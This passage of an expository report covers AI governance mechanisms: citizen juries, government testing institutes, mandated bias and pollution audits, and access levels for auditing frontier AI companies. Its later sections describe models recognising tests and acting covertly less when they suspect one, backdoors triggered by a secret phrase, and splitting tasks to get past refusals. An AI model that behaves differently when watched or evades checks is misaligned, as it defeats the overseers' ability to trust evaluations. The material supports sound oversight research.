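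The briefings gave jurors predictions that laypeople usually lack, such as how much accuracy they would lose by insisting on an explanation, so that they could weigh the harms. A pharmacist informs a patient on a blood thinner in much the same way, except that the jurors are deciding for other people. This approach works only if the experts' predictions are right, and whoever chooses the experts and words the question strongly influences the answer. With 18 jurors, one person changing sides moves the result by almost six percentage points.

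A final vote doesn't show how much the briefings changed anyone's mind. To find out, organisers can ask the same questions before and after, and also put them to a control group that gets no briefings:

effect = (panel after − panel before) − (control after − control before)

If support for an AI hiring system falls from 60% to 45% in the panel and from 60% to 55% in the control group, the briefings and discussion account for 10 points of the panel's 15-point fall. The other 5 points may be due to something that affected both groups, such as a scandal in the news that week. This comparison measures how much people's opinions changed, but not whether their new opinions are better.

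Juries like these can't enforce their conclusions, so their influence depends on whether an authority acts on them. In this case, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, helped commission the juries and used their conclusions in its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

### Government institutes that test models

Government institutes can test AI systems themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both began as "AI safety institutes" and were renamed in 2025. When the UK government announced the change, it said its institute would focus on serious security risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. Bias is the risk that the Stanford panel encounters most often, so the two kinds of body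 mostly look for different harms.

The institutes have relied largely on voluntary agreements for access to models. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test major new models before and after their release. Later that year it and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before the model's release, they had tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get round its safeguards. Such tests can reveal what an ethics board can't learn from a research plan, but the agreements gave the institutes no power to forbid a release.

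Government institutes can also keep test information confidential. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide by Canada's AI safety institute, recommends publishing as much as possible about a test except details that would help someone make a weapon or break a model's safeguards. Evaluators could share such details with the developer or with government institutes. The Canadian institute also suggests that impartial bodies like itself hold test questions that they never publish, because developers' training data may otherwise include the answers.

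### What the institutes agree on

The institutes work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Kenya, Japan and the European Union. In July 2026 the network completed *Best Practice*, its first guidance for outside evaluators. It covers automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers to a set of questions. The grading software is often another AI model.

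According to the guidance, evaluators should first define exactly what they want to measure and choose an existing test that measures it. They then have to get the model to perform at the level that matters for the test's purpose, which the guidance calls capability elicitation, because a badly worded prompt can make a dangerous model look harmless.

Trying many prompts creates a different problem, because the best score may be partly luck. Suppose a model would get half of all such questions right whatever the prompt, and an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions. If luck affects each attempt independently, the best of the 20 scores will average about 59%. The guidance therefore recommends using part of the questions, typically 70% to 80%, to adjust the prompts, and the rest only for the final score.

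Even a properly measured score is uncertain. The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its score on similar questions runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

Low scores on safety tests need particularly careful interpretation. The model may lack the ability, or it may have refused to answer or behaved differently because something in the question suggested a test. Under the guidance, evaluators should read the transcripts and report any signs that the model recognised the test. It is still unclear how to measure such recognition when the model doesn't mention it.

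The network left the interpretation of results out of the guidance, along with tests of AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people do harm. The guidance warns that automation can push evaluators towards measuring what a machine can easily score rather than what they care about.

### From a test score to a harm

A test score says little about harm without what evaluators call a risk model, a theory of how the ability they measured could hurt people. As a very simple example, the number of extra attacks a model makes possible each year is

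n × (s₁ − s₀)

where n is the number of people who attempt an attack, s₁ is their chance of success with the model, and s₀ is their chance without it. If 100 people try and the model raises their chance from 0.1% to 0.3%, there will be one extra attack every five years on average. A test of the model's knowledge provides some evidence about s₁ but none about n. A government institute can ask its country's security services about n, which a university board generally can't.

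The institutes have not agreed whether evaluators should use risk models. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists this as an open question, partly because some evaluations only compare models on public tests and aren't meant to measure risk. The institutes also hadn't settled how much evaluators should publish, how flexible their report templates should be, what to test first when money is short, or how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it.

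UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the answers that several members have since proposed. France's institute recommends starting with the decision the test is meant to inform and asking which results would change it. Singapore's recommends testing whole systems in realistic conditions, and judging how they reached an outcome as well as the outcome itself. For a medical chatbot, such a test would have to include the on-screen warnings and the documents the chatbot can look up, since both affect what a patient does.

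### Procedure and consequences

Critics say these institutions check whether people followed a procedure, not whether anyone got hurt. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that for some researchers, ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise to get through before starting work. Green and colleagues' experience fits this description, since 23 of the 43 boards demanded consent form sections that didn't apply to the study. The shortest NeurIPS statements, at two words each, also look like box-ticking.

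But the procedures sometimes change what people do. NeurIPS rejected four papers, and the team building AI tutors committed to keeping a teacher in the room. American ethics boards also deal with consequences, at least for participants, because researchers must promptly report unexpected problems to them and the boards can then suspend the study.

It is much less clear whether the changes prevent harm. The Stanford researchers measured what the panel said and how applicants felt about it. A proper test would compare the later outcomes of reviewed and unreviewed projects. If 10% of unreviewed projects eventually caused serious harm and review cut this to 5%, a trial would need about 430 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Stanford panel took about four years to review 160.

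Dawson and colleagues want reviewers to assess research after it is done as well as approve it beforehand. For AI projects, a reviewer could check which predicted harms occurred and whether the researchers kept their promises. The Stanford review planned to do some of this through researchers' annual reports to the funder. Such reports can reveal a broken promise fairly soon, but many of the harms that worried the panel would come from other people using the work after the grant ends.

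## Evidence from audits required by law

Unlike a government institute, an auditor usually takes money from the company whose model it tests. Even when the law requires an audit, the company typically chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose a customer by reporting problems. Someone has to repeat the auditors' measurements to find out how often this leads to dishonesty, because a false reading in an audit report looks just like a true one.

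### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines legally required audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Under a scheme that began in 1996, highly polluting plants there had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler fumes, and reported to the state regulator.

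Some auditors were apparently making up their readings, even though the rules looked strict. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. The rules required each audit team to have members with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified teams every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing false reports.

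The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 of them under the usual system and changed four things for the other 233:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, typically about ten days after the auditor.
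4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants audited under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler fumes, but the colleges found that 59% were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

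Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Under the new system the figure was about 5%, a reduction of 81%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved and didn't simply attract more honest or more capable ones.

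Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the other plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported accurately. The regulator threatened to close plants, or cut off their utilities, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

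Every plant under the new system got all the changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The changes also seem to depend on one another. A better-paid auditor can go on inventing readings if nobody checks the work. If plants still choose their auditors, even an auditor whose work is checked gains from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the measurements.

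The accuracy bonus may have had its own effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the comparison group. But the researchers introduced the bonus for all of these auditors at once, so another change that year could explain part of the increase.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits. They followed it for only two years, and in the longer run auditors might have found ways to collude with the people checking them. The reform would also be harder to copy for AI. Pollution has a unit of measurement and a legal limit, a second team can repeat an instrument reading at the same pipe, and Gujarat's regulator was already willing to cut off a plant's electricity.

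### What New York's bias audit computes

New York City was the first place to require independent audits of commercial AI systems. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated tools that employers use to choose people for jobs or promotions. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says it began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Employers must have each tool independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tool.

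The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, and of each combination of the two. Its main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

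American regulators have long used a ratio of 0.8 as a rule of thumb, known as the four-fifths rule. A lower ratio suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look, but it doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing that number and keep using the tool, although it may still be sued under other laws.

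The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks the right people. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample, even though it would be unfair to every well-qualified applicant. The law also doesn't require auditors to examine age or disability, so an audit could fail to report that a tool rejects everyone over 50.

Missing information makes even this simple calculation unreliable. Suppose another 20 people in the example didn't state their sex. If all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 120, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.67. If all were women whom it selected, the rate would be 60 / 120, and the ratio would be 1. The published ratio would be 0.8 whether there was a serious disparity or none.

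Gerchick and colleagues found such gaps in 83% of the 116 audits they collected. In several audits, more people had missing information than complete information. When the researchers calculated the extremes as above, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Missing answers are unlikely to be so one-sided, and the share below 0.8 fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that people with missing information resembled the rest.

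### Employers who publish nothing

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024).

The study doesn't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used any such tool, others may have sent notices by email, and 124 had no jobs open in the city at the time. The law also covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human decisions, which the city takes to mean that the tool's output outweighs every other factor or can be used to overrule a person's conclusion. Two employers using identical software could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the law applies to them. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said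 that the law didn't apply to them.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others were required to. One employer said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York. That might protect applicants from a biased tool, but the recruiters who assess them instead might also be biased, and nobody audits their decisions.

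Employers also have reasons to hide an unfavourable audit. A year of maximum daily fines for one violation comes to $547,500, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit could help the people suing. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. Yet in a related study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with two low ratios before the students began their search.

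Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits in their larger collection, which runs to November 2024. Both findings can be true because each audit reports many ratios. If an audit contained 20 ratios and each had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, more than half of such audits would include at least one. Headlines about "most audits" and "most ratios" can therefore give opposite impressions of the same results.

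### Who counts as an auditor

For the related study *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists involved with the law. The interviewees disagreed widely about who was a legitimate auditor. The law requires auditors to be independent, with no financial stake in the tool or the employer, but it doesn't specify what expertise they need or how much other work for the client is acceptable.

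Auditors also struggled to get data. Most employers rent their tools from software companies, which hold much of the information an auditor needs. The law places duties on the employer but not on the software company, partly because a city has little power over companies based elsewhere. Employers may use an audit that pools data from several of the software's customers. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that had published the audit. An employer that rejects everyone with a score below 90 could rely on results that came mostly from employers with a cut-off of 50.

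When there is too little real data, the law lets auditors use test data. About 16% of the reports did so, and the quality varied widely. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores at random. Such an audit doesn't measure how the tool treats people, and it will usually find no bias, since random numbers don't depend on anyone's race. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" when information on race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

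### A regulator that waited for complaints

The city's enforcement relied mainly on complaints, which works poorly for this kind of harm. An applicant who never hears back doesn't know whether software rejected her, let alone whether it rejects women more often than men.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the right agency. The staff also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, where the city had found one in the same audits.

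The city could have found more of them without hiring anyone. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the agency had arranged for technical help from the city's technology office but didn't consistently use it. After the review, the agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. The annual audits were not designed to show those effects.

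Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, so publishing a bad result isn't enough to comply. Connecticut's law, whose rules for hiring tools apply from October 2027, requires employers to notify applicants but doesn't require bias audits. If someone sues for discrimination, though, courts can consider whether the employer tested for bias. This gives employers a reason to test, whereas under New York's law the results of a test can become a liability.

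### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 has a much wider scope. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including risks to elections, public health, children and fundamental rights. They must then take measures to reduce those risks. The assessment includes the algorithms that recommend posts and videos, so the act covers some of the remote effects that New York's law leaves out.

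Each company must also pay for an independent audit every year. It picks the auditor, but Article 37 of the act sets some conditions. The auditor must have expertise in risk management and auditing, and its fee may not depend on the result. It may not audit the same service for more than ten years in a row, and it may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year. The company has to give the auditor access to its premises and all relevant data. Large accounting firms do many of the audits. In the first round, for example, EY audited Meta and Google, and KPMG audited TikTok.

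The companies published the first reports in late 2024. For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A positive conclusion on systemic risks means that the company carried out the assessment the law requires, or took suitable measures in response. It doesn't mean that the risk is low. For example, an auditor could correctly report that a video service had assessed the risk of eating disorders among teenagers and adjusted its recommendations, even if no one knew whether fewer teenagers became ill.

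Before the act became law, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2021) warned in *Taming the Few* that a few very large platforms could capture the auditors who depended on them for business. Banning fees that depend on the audit's result doesn't remove this pressure, because the platform can hire another firm the next year. In Gujarat, false reports were still common even though the rules required auditors to rotate and threatened them with decertification.

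Another criticism, made by Keller (2024) in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform*, is that audits push companies towards standard procedures that leave a countable record. An auditor can easily check whether moderators answered 95% of complaints within a day, but it is much harder to check whether they made good decisions about a sarcastic post in Slovenian, or whether a recommendation system is gradually making political debate more hostile. There is no agreed way to measure harms like the last one, so each auditor has considerable freedom to decide what counts as enough.

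Enforcement is stronger than in New York. A company whose audit isn't fully positive must explain within a month how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The European Commission can also open its own investigations and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million after investigating issues including misleading verification badges and researchers' access to data.

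### What better-qualified auditors could fix

An audit has to get several things right before it can reveal a harmful system to the public. As a rough model, the share of harmful systems it reveals is

s × d × t × p

where s is the share of harmful systems that the audit covers, d is the chance that the auditor detects the harm, t is the chance that the auditor reports it truthfully, and p is the chance that the report becomes public. Suppose these are 50%, 60%, 70% and 30%. The audits then reveal about 6% of harmful systems. Better auditors who detect 90% of the harms raise this to about 9%. Making every report public, with the original auditors, raises it to 21%.

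The numbers are invented, but New York seems to have had trouble with all four factors. Training would help most with detection. A competent statistician wouldn't test a hiring tool on random numbers or offer reassurance when most of the data was missing. Experienced auditors could also agree on methods, so that one firm's "pass" meant the same as another's.

Expertise alone can't set the standard, though. Someone still has to decide whether an impact ratio of 0.75 is acceptable, or how much risk to teenagers a video service may leave in place. Training doesn't settle how to weigh these harms, just as it didn't settle the psychiatrists' dispute over disclaimers.

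Qualifications also do little to make auditors independent of their clients. Gujarat's auditors already had the relevant degrees and certificates, and the same firms reported more honestly once plants could no longer choose them and somebody checked their work. Proposals for auditing frontier AI companies therefore include rules on independence as well as competence. Even an excellent auditor can't examine a tool if its owner has decided that the law doesn't apply to it, or force a client to publish the audit report. More expertise at the city agency might have uncovered 17 suspected violations instead of one, but someone would still have had to act on them.

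## Access and methods in audits of frontier systems

An audit of a frontier AI company is harder to check than a pollution audit in Gujarat, because the company runs many systems at once, changes them often and decides what outsiders may see. Even an auditor who tests one system carefully and reports the result honestly can leave readers with a wrong idea of how risky the company is.

### Right about a part, wrong about the whole

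Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and they describe four ways of making one.

An auditor may evaluate the wrong system, because a company can have a public chatbot, cheaper versions of it, versions for particular customers and internal models the public never sees. If the auditor finds no problems in the public chatbot, that result doesn't cover, for example, a version adapted for a pharmacy chain.

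Configuration drift happens when the system changes after the test. A model's behaviour depends on the instructions, filters and tools around it, so a company can change how the product behaves without changing the model. For example, if the company connects the chatbot to web search the week after the audit, the chatbot may start repeating advice about doses from internet forums.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model may refuse to plan a cyberattack when asked in a single conversation, yet carry out every step when a program splits the plan into small tasks. Conversely, a model with worrying tendencies may do little harm behind strong controls, and an auditor who tests only the model will then overstate the risk.

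The fourth error is checking the wrong security boundary. A company may protect its public service well but keep the model's weights on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

An auditor of a frontier system has to examine the company's models, computing hardware and decision-making. Hardware records matter because training a large model takes a great deal of computing power. If a company can account for only 80% of the computing power it used, the rest may have gone into a model the auditor doesn't know about.

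### AI Assurance Levels

Few audits will examine all of this, so readers need to know how much to trust each one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The higher levels include the access of the lower ones. Levels from AAL-2 up also include a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
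|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Questions to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Some model internals; safety cases; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across the company | Full internals of all models; training data; any process, decision or relevant member of staff | Logs that reveal tampering; inspections of buildings at short notice |
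| Methods | The auditor's own tests; limited attempts to break safeguards | Repeating some of the company's tests; checking that the tested model is the deployed one; stronger attacks | Constant automatic monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Several independent teams; tests of the hardware; rewards for whistleblowers |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies; basic failures of safeguards | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
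| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to bring out; hidden systems; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Completely new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in trusted encryption methods |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
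| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Possible already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

An assurance level measures how confident the auditor is in its conclusions, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

The level also limits what an auditor can reasonably claim. At AAL-1 the auditor might report that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but she has taken most of what the company told her on trust. At AAL-2 she could say that she repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Even AAL-3 wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the company would take any chance to cheat, at least when the stakes are very high. Brundage and colleagues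 intend AAL-4 for purposes such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety. For now they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The scale is only a proposal. The paper calls the levels "preliminary sketches" and attaches "very high uncertainty" to the costs. Many of the people who wrote it work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR, and would probably get more work if companies adopted the scale.

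Nobody has validated it yet either. Researchers could do so by hiding known faults in a mock company, sending in teams with different amounts of access, and counting the faults each team found. Brundage and colleagues suggest an easier check, whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Agreement wouldn't prove the auditors right, just as it wouldn't have proved the psychiatrists right. But if two auditors with the same files disagreed about whether a company was concealing something, an "AAL-2" rating from either would mean little.

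### Harms outside the scale

Brundage and colleagues limit audits to harms that someone can link directly to what a company did or failed to do. These include deliberate misuse, accidents, thefts of models or data, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI systems, such as emotional dependence. They leave out structural effects, which come from the way AI changes society as a whole. Their examples include the gradual loss of skills as people let AI do their thinking, and greater harm from power cuts because so much of the economy runs on AI.

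If young doctors in some country used five companies' chatbots and never learned to diagnose patients well without them, each company could still pass an AAL-4 audit. No company would have caused the problem alone, and it could arise even if every chatbot answer were correct. An auditor inside one company would see only the questions doctors asked that company's chatbot, not how well the doctors diagnose patients on their own.

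The highest level of assurance can leave people knowing very little about remote harms that arise from many uses of a system combined. It can still cover some other remote harms, such as an injury to someone who never used the system, if the company's conduct led to it.

Brundage and colleagues think companies could publish information that would help others study structural effects, and they don't oppose audits of these effects. They also compared their list of risks with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every incident that involved frontier systems and caused very significant harm. However, a slow loss of skills would hardly appear in a database built mostly from news reports.

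### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a company can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. Two of its five authors also worked on the AAL proposal, so the two papers are not independent.

Evaluators' access to a model can be divided into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers. They may also be able to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, or use a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and lets evaluators fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. White-box access lets them examine and change everything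 inside the model, including its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

Definitions of access levels vary. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), for example, counts the full chain of thought as grey-box access. An audit report that says only "black-box access" is therefore ambiguous.

Deeper access should reduce both false negatives, where the evaluator misses a dangerous ability, and false positives, where the evaluator overestimates an ability.

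Black-box testing is prone to false negatives because nobody can try every possible request. If a model gives a dangerous "yes" to a certain question once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who asks it 5,000 times has about a 61% chance of never seeing that answer. With grey-box access, she may be able to read the model's log-probabilities, which show how likely it is to choose each possible next word. A single try could then reveal the danger, though the advantage is smaller for long answers. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed.

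White-box access helps most with behaviour that has an unusual trigger. For example, someone may have tampered with a model so that it writes insecure code only after a secret phrase. An evaluator who doesn't know the phrase could test the model for months without seeing the problem, but a search of its internals has some chance of finding it.

Information about a model can prevent false positives. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which impressed people by drawing a unicorn in a programming language made for diagrams. The drawing is less impressive if the training data contained many similar ones, but outsiders couldn't check this. More time can also prevent false positives, because evaluators can repeat a test that gave an alarming result to see whether it was a fluke.

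Charnock and colleagues argue for these benefits but do not measure how much the error rates change. Most of the evidence for white-box methods comes from models whose weights are public. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had piloted such access on a closed model. Deeper access could even add false positives. An evaluator who retrains a model until it explains how to make a poison has found an upper limit on the model's capabilities, which customers who can't retrain it may never approach.

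A hypothetical example shows why error rates matter. Suppose one model in ten has a certain dangerous ability. A shallow test misses half of these models and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. A deeper test misses 20% and raises a false alarm for 5%. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to about 6% with the shallow test and about 2% with the deeper one. After an alarm, the chance rises to about 36% with the shallow test and 64% with the deeper one. A government deciding whether to delay a release might reasonably act on an alarm from the deeper test but ask for more tests after an alarm from the shallow one.

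Evaluators often lack time. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's 2025 models. Extra documents help little if evaluators have no time to read them. Log-probabilities can partly make up for limited time because they give precise results from fewer tries. But if someone has hidden a trigger in the model, even a complete copy of the training data is a poor substitute for examining the model's internals.

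### Models that recognise a test

More black-box testing doesn't help if the model behaves differently during tests. Recent models sometimes write in their chain of thought that they seem to be in an evaluation, and they may then behave better than they would in real use. The rate of bad behaviour that the evaluator observes is

observed rate = r × t + (1 − r) × u

where r is the share of tests that the model recognises, t is how often it misbehaves in those, and u is how often it misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If r is 80%, t is 2% and u is 20%, the evaluator observes 5.6%, although the rate in real use may be closer to 20%. Running the tests 100,000 times only gives a more precise version of the wrong number.

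Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often OpenAI's o3 acted covertly, for example by breaking a rule and hiding it. When the researchers removed the passages of reasoning in which the model speculated about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which an evaluator with ordinary black-box access couldn't have done.

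A model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them in its written reasoning, so reading the reasoning isn't enough to detect this. By examining the activations of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found unwritten signs of test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written ones. With a newer method, Anthropic found unwritten signs 16% of the time. The rate of unwritten signs depends a good deal on the method, so neither 6.5% nor 16% is a precise measurement.

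Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's chain of thought and activations, to versions with fewer safeguards, and to fine-tuning. Some companies can also suppress the internal patterns associated with a model recognising that it is being tested. Anthropic did this with two of its models and saw some increase in certain kinds of bad behaviour. When a company's own team uses such tools, Apollo Research asks that outside evaluators get equivalent ones, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need them.

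This would at least stop a company from basing a safety claim on a method that nobody else can try. But Apollo Research tests models for the leading AI companies, so it has an interest in better access. It also claims more than its figures support when it says evaluators must assume that models always recognise tests and that this materially affects every black-box result. If a model recognised only 7% of tests, the observed rate with the same t and u would be 18.7%, which is close to the true rate. However, evaluators without access to the model's internals can't tell whether it recognises 7% of tests or 80%.

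Suppressing a pattern may also disturb the model in other ways, so an auditor should suppress an unrelated pattern for comparison. If this makes the model misbehave just as much, the extra bad behaviour may have nothing to do with recognising tests.

### The companies' security objections

A frontier model can cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train, and anyone who obtains its weights can use it for free. Companies worry that evaluators might leak the weights, take ideas to a competitor, or lose a list of tricks that defeat the safeguards. Companies also have to find staff to supervise each visit.

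Hurel and colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts about the risks of giving people access to AI models, in a project that Google supported. They rated the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, because someone could use it to remove safeguards or plant a hidden trigger. The ability to ask a model questions was among the least risky, but with enough answers, a competitor can train a copy of the model. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this. Even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design.

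Companies have some reason to fear leaks. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. But Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative, and most of their examples did not involve evaluators. Nobody has published figures on how often evaluators leak secrets, so it is hard to say whether companies are too cautious.

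Meta handed over the model itself, but evaluators rarely need that. A company can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators run grey-box and some white-box tests through a restricted connection. For the most sensitive material, evaluators can work in a guarded room at the company. Firms considering a merger do something similar when they let a small, separate team see confidential files and keep that team out of commercial decisions.

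Access can also be tiered, so that evaluators get only what their task requires. Someone who tests whether a chatbot encourages self-harm doesn't need the design of the company's data centres. Hurel and colleagues also recommend passwords that expire automatically when the work ends, because attackers can use forgotten accounts to break in. Charnock and colleagues think ordinary safeguards like these already make grey-box access safe enough. White-box access is harder to protect, and they present it as more experimental.

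### Mutual privacy

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees the questions can train its next model on them. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators usually test a closed model on the company's own servers, where the company could record everything they type. Some companies promise certain customers that they keep no records, but an evaluator may be unable to verify this.

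Measures that protect one side can expose the other. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing their questions for signs of theft, but those logs would contain the evaluators' test. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs to know something the other has good reason to hide.

They suggest three solutions, all unfinished. A neutral intermediary could watch both sides and tell each only what it needs to know, if the two could agree on someone to trust. Cryptography might one day prove that a company isn't recording the questions, but in 2025 the three authors knew of no work on this. The third option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that can run a test without revealing the model to the evaluator or the questions to the company. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have helped try this,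 but only on small systems not in commercial use. One demonstration still revealed the model's design to the evaluator.

Keeping evaluation methods secret can also make an audit less effective. After METR, then called ARC, evaluated one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a company can give most of this help by telling evaluators more about the model, without the evaluators having to reveal their test.

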